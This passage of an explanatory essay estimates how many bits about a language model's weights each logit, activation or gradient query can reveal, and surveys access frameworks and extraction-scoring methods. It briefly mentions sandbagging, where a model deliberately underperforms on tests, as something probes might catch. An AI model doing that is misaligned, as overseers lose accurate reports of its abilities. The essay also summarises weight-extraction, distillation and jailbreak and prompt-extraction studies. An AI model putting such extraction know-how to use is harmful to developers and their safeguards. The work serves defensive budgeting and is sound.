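# How many bits about a model's weights each internal-access query reveals

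## Internal-access queries and the risk they pose to model weights

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. Its output depends on its weights (or parameters), the billions of numbers set during training. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models secret. Outsiders send an input to the company's servers and get a reply, and each such exchange is one query.

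Most customers get only text from a model. Researchers who test models for dangerous abilities, or who study how models work inside, often also want the scores behind each word, the intermediate values of the computation, or the rates at which the output would change if some internal value changed. Every one of those replies is computed from the secret weights, so each may reveal something about them. Someone who collected enough replies might recover the weights, or build a working copy of the model without recovering them, which is called model extraction.

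### One prompt through a language model

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has about 70 billion weights, is a convenient example because its published dimensions allow exact counts. Nobody needs to extract its weights, since anyone can download them. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is".

First the software splits the prompt into tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. A short, common word is usually one token, but a longer word may be several. For example, "computation" may split into "com", "put" and "ation" (Bucknall and Trager, 2023, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*). The example model has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. For each token in the prompt, the software looks up a vector, which is a list of 8,192 numbers.

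That vector then passes through 80 layers. Each layer multiplies it by large matrices of weights and adds the result back to it. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens; the other part, a feed-forward network, works on each token separately. The running vector, one per token, is the residual stream. Activations are all the intermediate numbers that the model computes along the way, including the residual stream, the attention patterns and the values of single neurons in the feed-forward network. (Bucknall and Trager list the residual stream apart from activations. Here the word covers both.)

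After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final token's vector into 128,256 logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If token i has logit zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

"Paris" presumably gets the highest probability. A sampling rule picks a token, the software appends it to the prompt, and the model runs again to produce the next one. Some services return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the pᵢ, instead of logits. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves every pᵢ unchanged, so a full set of log-probabilities determines the logits except for that constant. A service that returns only the few highest values reveals much less.

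Computing a gradient takes a second pass through the model, from the output back toward the input. The researcher picks a number, usually a loss, which measures how wrong the output is (for example, minus the log-probability of "Paris"). The software then applies the chain rule layer by layer to find how fast that number would change if an input, an activation or a weight changed slightly. Developers use these rates to update the weights during training, but a researcher with gradient access sees the rates without changing the weights.

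The replies differ enormously in size. The counts below are arithmetic from Meta's published dimensions.

| What the researcher asks for | Size of the reply in the example model |
|---|---|
| Text | 1 token out of 128,256 |
| Logits for the next token | 128,256 numbers |
| Residual stream of one token after one layer | 8,192 numbers |
| Residual stream of one token after every layer | 655,360 numbers |
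| Gradient of a loss with respect to one token's input vector | 8,192 numbers |
| Gradient of a loss with respect to all the weights | about 70 billion numbers |

A large reply to an internal-access query may reveal little about the model's weights. Some of its numbers may be predictable from the others, and some may depend more on the prompt than on the weights.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

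Evaluators usually describe their access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as the ability to query a system and see its outputs, sometimes including its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model produces before its answer). Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals (logits, log-probabilities and some activations). White-box access lets an evaluator view and change activations, gradients and logits, and fine-tune the model (train it further) with a loss function of their own choosing.

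Charnock and colleagues combine model access, documents and time into three levels. They wrote these with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in mind, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Access Level 1 (AL1) is black-box access with minimal information. AL2 is grey-box and adds log-probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, a choice of sampling algorithm and the responses of the safety classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. AL3 is white-box. Evaluators get activations only at AL3, along with gradients, even though the taxonomy classes activations as grey-box access.

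Others use the same labels differently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, uses AL1 to AL3 but puts selected activations at AL2 and the weights themselves at AL3. This difference is large here because an evaluator who can read the weights does not need to extract them through queries. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes a more relevant level, "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run arbitrary processes on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. The amount each query leaks matters at this level and at grey-box access.

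### Why researchers want more than text

A lot of research needs only a model's text output. Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers, and they found that evaluators who test what a model can do mostly need to sample from it many times. By contrast, interpretability researchers try to explain how a model arrives at its output, and none of the 25 interpretability papers in the sample relied only on an API (a programmatic connection to a model on someone else's servers). Fourteen used models to which the researchers had internal access, nine used open models, and two used a mixture. The researchers were mainly interested in activations, and one interviewee said that "all the techniques are based on activations".

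Logits let an evaluator measure rare behaviour with fewer samples. If a model gives a dangerous one-token answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who sees only text needs tens of thousands of samples to catch it a few times, while one who sees the logits can read its probability from a single reply. Researchers can also train small classifiers, called probes, on a model's activations, which are its internal numbers. Charnock and colleagues suggest that probes may help to catch sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Tlaie and Farrell list detecting backdoors as one use of gradients. A backdoor is a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular phrase triggers it, so someone who tests only with ordinary prompts may never trigger it.

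It is harder to say how much these methods would add on a frontier model. Charnock and colleagues report that white-box methods have proved useful on open models, but that as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

### Why developers fear theft

A model's weights are the product of the developer's research spending. Hurel and colleagues put the loss of that investment, to competitors or state-sponsored groups, at the centre of developers' worries about outside evaluators. Losing the weights is also a safety concern, because a company can refuse requests, monitor use and close accounts only while the model runs on its own servers. Bucknall and Trager point out that misuse may be very hard to prevent once a capability has spread.

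Hurel and colleagues describe two very different cases of "theft". In February 2023 Meta gave LLaMA, an early ancestor of the example model, to approved researchers, and the full weights were leaked on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Counting queries would not have prevented this leak. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large-scale automated querying to distil its models. Distillation means training a new model on an existing model's outputs, which does not require any of the original's weights.

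People who study model extraction distinguish between accuracy and fidelity, two aims that the DeepSeek allegation makes easy to confuse. Accuracy means the copy performs well at the task, while fidelity means it computes the same function as the original, including its mistakes. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a copy also answers 90 correctly but misses a different ten. The copy matches the original's accuracy, but both are right on only 80 questions. A copy with perfect fidelity would give the same reply as the original to every possible input.

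A thief who wants a useful product will settle for accuracy, and may get it with a network of another size and shape. Fidelity is worth more to someone who wants to prepare attacks on a copy and then use them on the original. Bits about the weights have much more to do with fidelity. A distilled model can be excellent while its maker knows next to nothing about the original's weights, so a developer could keep a perfect count of weight bits and still lose most of the commercial value of its model. (Even perfect fidelity does not settle every weight. If the neurons in a layer trade places, along with their connections, the function stays the same.)

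### What the access frameworks say about extraction

Charnock and colleagues describe a risk that grows with the depth of access. With grey-box access, they write, an evaluator may be able to use log-probabilities to work out architectural details such as the model's hidden dimension (8,192 in the example model), as Carlini and colleagues demonstrated on production models in 2024. White-box access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reverse-engineer the model, perhaps including its weights. Charnock and colleagues cite extraction experiments from 2018 to 2024 for this, but do not estimate how well those results would apply to a frontier model. They conclude that AL2 is "unlikely to pose significant security risks" and that an API that keeps the parameters on the developer's servers can reduce the risk of deeper access.

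Hurel and colleagues assess risk more systematically, with an Access–Risk Matrix that rates most combinations of access type and risk type as low, medium or high. They developed it through three workshops and further consultation, involving 39 experts in all, and Google supported the project. For model theft, the matrix rates query and inference access as medium, with distillation as the main concern, and read access to model internals as high. A high rating means that the access is a primary mechanism for the threat and that the attack would be significantly harder without it.

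That second rating can't be applied to activation queries alone, because its row covers access to activations, architecture and the weights themselves. The threats listed in the cell are the direct removal of weights and the theft of the architectural blueprint. Reading the weights is clearly a primary mechanism for stealing them, but the matrix has no separate rating for a researcher who receives activations for a few thousand prompts. Logits have a similar problem, since they share a row with plain text, and gradients have no row. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and expect later evidence to change them, so these gaps are more a limit on what readers should conclude from the matrix than a fault in it.

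The earliest and strongest claim comes from Bucknall and Trager, who write that someone with comprehensive access to activations can approximately infer the weights "without significant difficulty". They give no citation or figure. Their reasoning is presumably that activations are the inputs and outputs of known operations with unknown weights, so each observed pair gives equations in those weights, and enough equations determine them. But the difficulty depends on how comprehensive the access is, including whether the researcher sees every layer or only one, whether the activations are rounded, and how many prompts they cover. Bucknall and Trager left the inspection of internals out of the research API they recommended in 2023 because the internals were sensitive and the methods that use them were immature.

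### Whether any framework sets a number

All four works describe leakage as growing with access, and two describe it as accumulating. Hurel and colleagues warn of "cumulative and persistent information extraction" by people with long-term access. Tlaie and Farrell describe an adversary who systematically queries an evaluation API to reverse-engineer sensitive components, and note that this works best when the API returns fine-grained replies without enough rate-limiting.

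If leakage accumulates, a developer might be able to add up how many bits its replies have revealed about the weights and stop a researcher at a total it can justify. To set this cap, or leakage budget, the developer would need to know the leakage ceiling (the most bits a reply could carry) and the demonstrated rate (the bits per query that the best published method has recovered).

None of the frameworks goes that far. Bucknall and Trager propose matching access to trust and giving each project the minimum access it needs. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers limit API access, review query patterns and log sessions, but set no thresholds. Tlaie and Farrell propose strict limits on query types and bandwidth, but also give no figures.

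The only firm number in Charnock and colleagues' levels is a minimum duration, which is 20 business days for AL1 and AL2 and more than 20 for AL3. The minimum is meant to protect evaluators from being rushed, and it doesn't limit the number of queries. A script that sends one prompt a second for eight hours a day would send 576,000 prompts in 20 days. Whether that is enough to recover the weights depends on what each reply contains.

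## What counts as a bit about the weights

A bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. Learning which of 256 equally likely possibilities is true gives eight bits, because halving 256 eight times leaves one. We count what a query reveals about a model's weights by starting with every set of weights the model might have and checking how many still fit the reply.

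### A neuron with two weights

Take a single artificial neuron with two weights, w₁ and w₂, each a whole number from 0 to 15. Each weight takes up four bits. The neuron multiplies its two inputs by the weights and adds the results:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

A researcher knows this formula but not the weights, so she starts with 16 × 16 = 256 candidate pairs, or eight bits of uncertainty. The true weights are 5 and 9.

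She sends the inputs (1, 1) and gets back 14. Fifteen pairs of weights add up to 14, from (0, 14) to (14, 0), so 15 candidates remain. That leaves log₂ 15, or about 3.9, bits unknown, so the reply gave her about 4.1 bits. Next she sends (1, 0) and gets back 5, so w₁ is 5 and w₂ is 9, which leaves one candidate.

The number of queries is a poor measure of leakage on its own. If her second query had been (2, 2), the reply would have been 28, twice the first reply, and all 15 candidates would have remained. But the single query (16, 1) would have returned 89 and identified both weights, because every pair of weights gives a different value of 16w₁ + w₂.

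How much a query reveals also depends on the reply. If both weights had been 0, the query (1, 1) would have returned 0 and left one candidate instead of 15. A developer has to decide whether to allow a query before anyone knows the reply, so an average over the possible replies is useful.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the average number of bits someone gains by learning the value of an uncertain quantity. If the quantity Y takes the value y with probability p(y), its entropy is

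H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

The entropy of 256 equally likely values is eight bits. The neuron's output for the input (1, 1) has an entropy of only about 4.7 bits. It ranges from 0 to 30, and these values are not equally likely, since 16 of the 256 weight pairs add up to 15 and only one adds up to 0.

Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about one quantity that comes from seeing another. It is the same in both directions, so one can work out how much the reply Y reveals about the weights W from the reply's side, with X standing for the input:

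I(W; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, W).

The first term is the researcher's uncertainty about the reply when she knows only the input. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if she also knew the weights. This second term is zero for the neuron, as for any deterministic model, because the input and the weights determine the reply. The mutual information therefore equals the entropy of the reply, so the query (1, 1) reveals an average of 4.7 bits about the weights and leaves 3.3 bits of uncertainty about them.

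This entropy measures the researcher's uncertainty about the reply to one known prompt, not how much replies vary across prompts. Two prompts may produce completely different activations and still reveal nothing about the weights, if the researcher could have calculated both in advance. Likewise, the reply "Paris" to "The capital of France is" reveals almost nothing, since nearly every candidate set of weights would produce it.

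The second term matters for sampled text because sampling is random. If a researcher already knows that a model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, the next answer has one bit of entropy. All of that entropy comes from the random choice of token, so the answer provides no information about the weights.

### Later queries and prior knowledge

The chain rule splits the leakage from two replies into what the first reveals and what the second adds to it. Leaving out the inputs, which the researcher knows,

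I(W; Y₁, Y₂) = I(W; Y₁) + I(W; Y₂ | Y₁).

For the queries (1, 1) and (1, 0), the sum is 4.7 + 3.3 = 8 bits. On its own, (1, 0) would have revealed 4 bits, but part of its reply repeats what (1, 1) already revealed. For (1, 1) and (2, 2), the sum is 4.7 + 0 = 4.7 bits, because the second query adds nothing new. The total cannot exceed the 8 bits the researcher lacked at the start, regardless of the number of queries.

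A researcher can also choose each query based on earlier replies. *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* compares this adaptive approach with fixing every query in advance, and measures the leakage from a sequence of observations as the average reduction in uncertainty. Adapting can make the replies more informative, but it doesn't raise the maximum number of bits each reply can carry.

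The researcher's prior knowledge reduces the number of bits left to learn. If she knew that w₁ was 5, she would start with 16 candidates, and the query (1, 1) would reveal the remaining four bits. The same applies when a company builds a secret model from a public one. Suppose it changes 1% of the weights in Llama 3.1 70B and keeps the result secret. Someone who knows the public model and which weights changed has about 11 billion bits left to learn, instead of more than a trillion.

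A developer usually can't tell how much an outsider already knows, so any figure for mutual information depends on an assumption about that knowledge. This is awkward for a rule that has to apply to everyone.

### The leakage ceiling

The leakage ceiling, the most that a reply can reveal about the weights, avoids that assumption. Entropy is highest when every possible reply is equally likely, where it equals log₂ of the number of possible replies. A reply made of n numbers with b bits each can take at most 2ⁿᵇ forms, so its ceiling is at most n × b bits. The ceiling holds whatever the researcher knew beforehand and however she analyses the reply, since no calculation on a reply can add information about the weights. For the neuron, 31 possible sums give a ceiling of 4.95 bits, slightly above the 4.7 that the query (1, 1) reveals on average.

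Counting the example model's weights requires one more dimension, the feed-forward width, which Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives as 28,672. The paper rounds the vocabulary size to 128,000, but a configuration file for Llama 3 70B on Hugging Face lists the full figure, 128,256.

These dimensions agree with the total of 70.6 billion parameters that NVIDIA (2024) lists. They imply that each layer has 151 million weights in its attention part and 705 million in its feed-forward network, or 68.5 billion over 80 layers. The matrix that turns tokens into vectors and the matrix that produces the logits add 1.05 billion each, for a total of 70.55 billion weights. At 16 bits each, the weights occupy 1.13 trillion bits, or 141 gigabytes.

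The ceilings below are also arithmetic, with 16 bits for every number in a reply.

| Reply from the example model | Size | Leakage ceiling | Replies needed to hold 1.13 trillion bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled token | 1 of 128,256 tokens | 17 bits | 67 billion |
| Full logit vector for one token | 128,256 numbers | 2.05 million bits | 550,000 |
| Residual stream of one token after every layer | 655,360 numbers | 10.5 million bits | 108,000 |

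The last column gives the minimum number of replies that someone who knew only the dimensions would need to learn every stored bit. More would be needed in practice, because the column assumes that every bit of every reply is new information about the weights, and real replies contain much less. Logit vectors in particular are so closely related that most of a later one can be predicted from earlier ones.

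Still, the ceiling limits what short replies can reveal. If a script sends 576,000 prompts over 20 working days and gets one token back for each, the replies can reveal at most 9.8 million bits, less than 0.001% of the bits in the stored weights. If each reply is a full logit vector, the ceiling no longer rules anything out, because the replies together can hold slightly more bits than the stored weights.

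The ceiling also rises with prompt length, because the residual stream has a separate vector for each token. If a 1,000-token prompt returns all of its vectors, the ceiling is 10.5 billion bits, and the combined ceiling for 108 such prompts is large enough to hold the whole model. A limit on the number of prompts would not account for their length.

A reply usually has less entropy than its size in bits, even counting the parts that don't depend on the weights. A service that converts 16-bit logits to 32 bits before sending them doubles the size of the reply and adds no information. The number format can also use more bits than the values need. The example model uses bfloat16, which has one bit for a number's sign, eight for its exponent (the power of two that sets its rough size) and seven for its mantissa (the digits). In *LEXI*, Sun, Kanani and colleagues (2026) logged the activations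 of a small language model, Jamba-tiny-dev, and found that the eight exponent bits had at most about three bits of entropy, while the mantissa used its full seven. If activations in the example model are similar, each number carries about 11 bits, and the ceiling for one token's residual stream falls from 10.5 million bits to about 7.2 million.

### How precisely a thief needs the weights

In the mathematics of neural networks, a weight is a real number with infinitely many digits. Learning it exactly would take infinitely many bits, so measuring how much of a weight has leaked requires stating a precision. Suppose a weight is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. Locating it within an interval 1/512 wide picks out one of 1,024 intervals, which takes ten bits. Each further halving of the interval takes one more bit.

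One natural choice is to count the bits in the format the developer uses to store the weights. That is 16 bits per weight for the example model, but a useful copy may need fewer. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 70B Instruct FP8* is a version of the example model with 8-bit numbers. It scores 83.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 83.3 for the 16-bit version, and 94.3 against 95.3 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Eight bits per weight would come to about 560 billion bits, half the stored total.

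Benchmarks like these may miss some of the quality lost at lower precision. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, cite human ratings of Llama 3.1 405B in which the 8-bit version scored 1277 on coding and the 16-bit version 1293. They also cite a drop from 48.8% to 44.3% in a small reasoning model's average score on reasoning tests at 8 bits. So the number of bits a thief needs depends on the model and on how much loss of quality the thief will accept.

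### Stored bits that queries cannot determine

Even at full precision, a weight stored in 16 bits has less than 16 bits of uncertainty. Trained weights are mostly small numbers of similar size, which makes their exponents predictable. Zhang and colleagues found that the exponents in several language models have about 2.6 bits of entropy and take only about 40 of the 256 possible values. *ZipServ* (2026) reports 2.57 to 2.74 bits for three other models, in which the seven most common exponents cover over 95% of the weights. Zhang and colleagues also found that signs and mantissas hardly compress at all.

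Their method shrinks Llama 3.3 70B, a successor to the example model with almost exactly the same storage size, from 141.11 gigabytes to 96.14, or about 770 billion bits, without changing any weights. If the example model compresses as well, an outsider who knows what trained weights generally look like has at most about 770 billion bits to learn about it, and the other 360 billion stored bits were never secret from that person.

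The outsider cannot learn some of what is left from any number of queries, because the weights have symmetries. A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves every reply the same, such as swapping two feed-forward neurons along with their connections. Specifying the order of the 28,672 feed-forward neurons in one layer of the example model takes about 383,000 bits. Over 80 layers, that comes to about 31 million bits that nobody can recover from text, logits or the residual stream.

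Other symmetries change the values of the weights. Each feed-forward neuron in the example model multiplies two sums, only one of which passes through a nonlinear function first. Doubling the weights that produce the other sum and halving the neuron's outgoing weights leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged. The matrix that produces the logits has a larger symmetry, which is why Carlini, Paleka and colleagues could not recover the matrix exactly in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

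Whether a change counts as a symmetry depends on what the service returns. Someone who receives the value of every neuron in order can tell when two neurons have been swapped. More detailed access can therefore increase both how much there is to learn and how fast it can be learned. Here the increase is only 31 million bits, about 0.003% of the stored total, and a thief doesn't need those bits because a copy with the neurons in any order works perfectly.

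Redundancy is harder to count because, unlike the number of ways to order the neurons, it can't be worked out from the published dimensions without examining the trained model. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with a width of 768, effectively uses only 757 dimensions. If the model's final vectors have no component in the other 11 directions, no logit can depend on the weights that would act on those directions.

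### Estimates of information per parameter

The best-known measurement of how much information a weight holds in practice is by Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained small GPT-style models on strings of random tokens, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can lower its loss only by memorising them. They then measured how much the trained model's probabilities would help to compress those strings. As they enlarged the dataset, the total saving grew and then levelled off, and they took the plateau as the model's capacity.

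The result was about 3.6 bits per parameter. In their table of small models, the average was 3.51 bits for 16-bit weights and 3.83 for 32-bit weights, so doubling the storage increased capacity by only 9%.

Morris and colleagues' figure of 3.6 bits per parameter measures how much information about the training data ends up in the weights. At that rate, the example model would have a capacity of 254 billion bits. The weights also depend on their random initial values and on the order of the training data, and a thief who wants the exact weights needs those bits too. For the models in the experiment, the figure is therefore a lower bound on the information in the weights, and it can't serve as an upper bound on leakage.

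The measurement used only the probabilities that the models assigned to text, so unlimited queries for probabilities would, in principle, determine at least that much about the weights of one of these models. It is unclear how far this applies to a large model trained on ordinary text.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) gives a lower estimate of the capacity for factual knowledge, about 2 bits per parameter after sufficient training. Reducing the weights to 8 bits each left this capacity unchanged, while reducing them to 4 bits lowered it to 0.7 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) draws on this work and that of Morris and colleagues to give a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

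However, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits, or 0.83 with a slightly different fit, from a similar random-data test on another family of transformers (the type of network behind most language models). Those models were tiny, and the smallest memorised fewer than 5,000 bits in total. Capacity evidently varies with the architecture, the training and the task, so a developer can't assume that 3.6 holds for its own model.

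### Average leakage and the chance of a correct guess

Mutual information is an average, so it can hide a serious risk. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of lecture slides, reproduces two short programs that the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith used to demonstrate this in 2009. Both take a secret number and produce a public output. Suppose the secret is 64 bits long and every value is equally likely.

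One program prints the whole secret if the secret is divisible by 8, and prints 1 otherwise. The mutual information is about 8.2 bits, which leaves an average of 55.8 bits unknown, but one time in eight an onlooker learns the whole secret.

The other program always prints the last nine bits of the secret. An onlooker still has to guess the other 55 bits, with about a one in 36 quadrillion chance of getting them right in one try. But the program's mutual information is nine bits, which makes it look slightly worse than the first program.

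Smith's alternative was to measure the chance of a correct guess directly. The min-entropy of a secret is −log₂ of the probability of its likeliest value, that is, of the best single guess. For the weights W,

H∞(W) = −log₂ maxᵥ p(w).

The value after the reply is −log₂ of the best guess's average success probability over all possible replies. The min-entropy leakage is the value before the reply minus the value after it. When the program is deterministic and every secret is equally likely, the leakage is log₂ of the number of possible outputs. The program that tests for divisibility by 8 has 2⁶¹ + 1 possible outputs, so it leaks about 61 bits and leaves about three. The program that prints the last nine bits still leaks nine.

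The ceiling of log₂ N bits, where N is the number of possible replies, applies to min-entropy leakage as well as average leakage. Each possible reply leads to one best guess, and none of these guesses was more likely to be right before the query than the best guess overall. The chance of success can therefore grow at most N-fold, which is log₂ N bits. For the two-weight neuron, the query (1, 1) raises the chance of guessing both weights from 1 in 256 to 31 in 256. That is log₂ 31, or 4.95 bits, which equals the ceiling. A developer who budgets by the ceiling won't underestimate how much a query can improve an attacker's best guess, as one who budgets by average leakage might.

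Min-entropy is also limited because it counts only exact guesses. A thief who knows everything about the example model except the last mantissa bit of each weight is missing about 70 billion bits and has effectively no chance of guessing them all, but already has a very good copy. Smith doubted that a single number could describe every kind of threat, and weights are a harder case than passwords because nearly correct weights are still useful, unlike a nearly correct password.

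### Noisy replies

A developer can also add random noise to its replies, and repeating a query then becomes worthwhile. Fisher information, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, measures how sharply a noisy reply responds to a small change in a weight. If the reply is f(w) plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, its Fisher information about w is

F = (df/dw)² / σ².

After n independent replies, the standard error of an unbiased estimate of w is at least 1/√(nF). If each reply is the weight plus noise with σ = 0.1, then F = 100, so one reply gives the weight to within about 0.1 and a hundred give it to within about 0.01.

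The number of bits each new reply reveals falls quickly. If the weight was initially normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, n replies reveal ½ log₂(1 + 100n) bits about it. The first reply reveals 3.3 bits, and the next 99 together reveal another 3.3. Multiplying the first reply's leakage by 100 would give 333 bits, about 50 times the true total.

Sampled text is similar, with the random choice of token acting as the noise. A researcher can estimate a probability near one half to within about 5 percentage points by sampling 100 answers to a yes-or-no question. Halving the error takes 400 answers.

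With many weights, Fisher information becomes a matrix, which also shows which changes to the weights the queries can't detect. Suppose the two-weight neuron's outputs are noisy, and the researcher sends (1, 1) repeatedly. With enough repetitions, she can learn the sum of the weights as precisely as she likes. But raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount doesn't change the sum, so the Fisher information in that direction is zero however many times she repeats the query.

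### The demonstrated rate

A ceiling applies to every possible method, including those not yet invented, while the demonstrated rate is the number of bits per query that a published method has recovered.

Papers on model extraction rarely report bits. They usually report an error, so one has to convert it. A reasonable approximation for each weight is

bits recovered ≈ log₂(error of a guess without queries / error after extraction).

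Carlini and colleagues report both errors for the matrix that produces the logits. A randomly initialised model differs from the true weights by about 0.02 (root mean square). For LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model, their reconstruction was off by about 0.00005 after they allowed for the matrix's symmetry. That error is 400 times smaller, which amounts to a gain of about 8.6 bits per weight. A hypothetical method that recovered a million weights this precisely in 1,000 queries would have a demonstrated rate of 8,600 bits per query.

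The conversion is rough. Guessing zero for every weight would be more accurate than using a random model, which lowers the result by about half a bit. The count must also exclude weights that a symmetry leaves undetermined, or it will include bits that the method never recovered.

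## Published methods for scoring leakage per query

At least six published methods quantify what queries to a model reveal, but none of them measures how many bits the queries reveal about a language model's weights. Their scores concern other things, such as whether an attack will succeed, what architecture a model has, or what its training data contains.

### Bits about whether an attack succeeds

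The most promising title belongs to Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, a paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They treat an attack on a language model as an attempt to learn an unknown property, T. This can be a yes-or-no flag for whether a prompt gets the model to produce harmful output, or a hidden text that the attacker wants to recover. Z is whatever comes back from one query: the answer's tokens, perhaps with logits or the model's visible reasoning. The leakage per query is the mutual information I(Z;T). (They call this a "leakage budget", but it is a rate per query and not a cap on a total.)

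They argue that an attacker who accepts a failure rate of ε needs at least

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

queries. Doubling the leakage would then halve the minimum number of queries, while cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.01% would only double it.

Kaneko and Baldwin tested this on seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. The attacks tried to elicit harmful output, recover a developer's hidden instructions, or recover text that the researchers had made the model forget. Attackers who saw only answer tokens needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw logits needed about a hundred, and those who saw the full reasoning needed a few dozen.

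The formula closely fit the results for attackers who revised their prompts in response to earlier replies. It predicts a slope of −1 on a plot of log N against log I, and the seven models' average slopes ranged from −1.03 to −0.97. For attackers who only paraphrased a fixed set of prompts, the slopes were between −0.32 and 0.26, so extra leakage barely helped them.

The formula can't be a general lower bound, however. Suppose T is a fair coin flip and the reply states the result. The leakage is one bit, and one query reveals T with certainty, but for a failure rate ε of one in a thousand, the formula gives a minimum of ten queries. The proof starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result that means, roughly, that the replies must supply the entropy of T minus the uncertainty left by the allowed errors. For a yes-or-no property, that is never more than one bit, but the proof requires log₂(1/ε)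 bits, which has no upper limit. The formula is more reasonable when replies are noisy. If each reply matches the right answer only 60% of the time, the attacker needs many replies, and the number does grow with log(1/ε).

More importantly for a developer, T has nothing to do with the weights. Anyone can download the weights of the OLMo 2 and Llama 4 models, so no query can leak anything new about them, yet Kaneko and Baldwin measured leakage from these models as they did from GPT-4o mini. They estimated I(Z;T) using a yes-or-no success label, which has at most one bit of entropy, and they report that logits or visible reasoning add about half a bit per query. By contrast, a full logit vector from the example model has a leakage ceiling of 2.05 million bits, and the half-bit figure can't be used to estimate how much of that concerns the weights.

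Could T simply be the weights? Kaneko and Baldwin give a second version of the bound for a secret with K equally likely values:

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂K − 1) / I(Z;T).

This version is sound. If the secret is the example model's stored weights and each reply leaks as much as a full logit vector can hold, recovering the weights with a 1% failure rate takes at least 545,000 queries. Dividing the stored bits by the most a reply can hold gives almost the same number, 550,000. A better answer would need the true mutual information between a reply and the weights, which their experiments don't estimate.

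Kaneko and Baldwin's estimates are also lower bounds, because the small network trained to detect relations between replies and success may miss some. They call the result conservative, but a developer who uses it to set limits could underestimate the leakage.

### Scores for a copy and for an architecture

Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, come closer to model extraction. Marich is a method for choosing queries to a classifier, a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. The attacker sees only the label, and trains a copy on the replies. The method aims to maximise the mutual information between the copy's predictions and the original's. The attacker can't compute this directly, so Marich raises a lower bound on it:

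entropy of the copy's predictions − average loss of the copy on the original's labels.

In practice, this favours queries that the copy is unsure about, that differ from one another, and that resemble inputs on which the copy disagreed with the original.

One target was a simple classifier of handwritten digits that was right 90.8% of the time. Using 1,863 images of handwritten letters as queries, Marich produced a copy that was right on 74.0% of the digits, against 52.6% for the best competing method. A label with ten possible values carries at most 3.3 bits, so the replies could carry at most about 6,200 bits in total. A classifier of this kind has 7,850 weights for images of 28 by 28 pixels, so the replies gave less than 0.8 bits per weight on average. The copy was fairly accurate even though this is far too little information to determine the weights precisely.

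In another test, Karmakar and Basu used 8,429 queries to copy a ResNet, a deep image classifier, into a network with a different architecture. The copy reached 56.1% accuracy, against the original's 91.8%. The copy's weights don't correspond to the ResNet's, so agreement between the two models' predictions measures fidelity, not how many weights were recovered.

*AIRAVATA* (Duddu and Rao, 2019) presents an older score for how much an attacker knows about a model's design. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities linked by conditional probabilities. The network starts with five types of attack. Two use the model's replies, one uses the time the model takes to answer, and two need access to the hardware. These lead to six attributes an attacker might infer: the number of layers, the type of layer, the number of parameters in each layer, the activation function, the settings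 used in training, and the parameter values themselves. The network ends with the attacker's overall knowledge, which is "Low" for up to two attributes, "Medium" for three to five, and "High" for all six.

Duddu and Rao filled in the network from a table of the 32 combinations of attacks, marking which attributes each combination reveals according to earlier papers. An attacker who combines the two reply-based attacks has a 74% chance of reaching "High". Adding the timing attack doesn't change that probability, because timing reveals only the number of layers, which the attacker already knows.

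They also report a gain in bits for each attribute, ranging from 0.227 to 0.556. The gain measures information about the three-level knowledge label, which can hold at most 1.58 bits. Parameter values have the lowest score, 0.227 bits, just below the number of layers at 0.251. In the example model, the number of layers is a single small integer, while the weights take up 1.13 trillion bits. The score also doesn't account for how many queries an attack needs, so it can't be used as a rate per query.

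### Scores that run during service

A developer who wants to enforce a limit needs a running score for each user. Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, designed one for decision trees, models that sort an input through a series of questions until it reaches a final branch, or leaf, which gives the label. Their monitor trains its own tree on the queries and replies of each user. It then checks how well this tree sorts a validation set S, which the model's owner supplies:

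IG(S, tree) = H(S) − Σₗ (|Sₗ| / |S|) H(Sₗ).

Here H is the entropy of the true labels and Sₗ is the part of S that ends up in leaf l. The user's score is the information gain of the monitor's tree as a percentage of the owner's.

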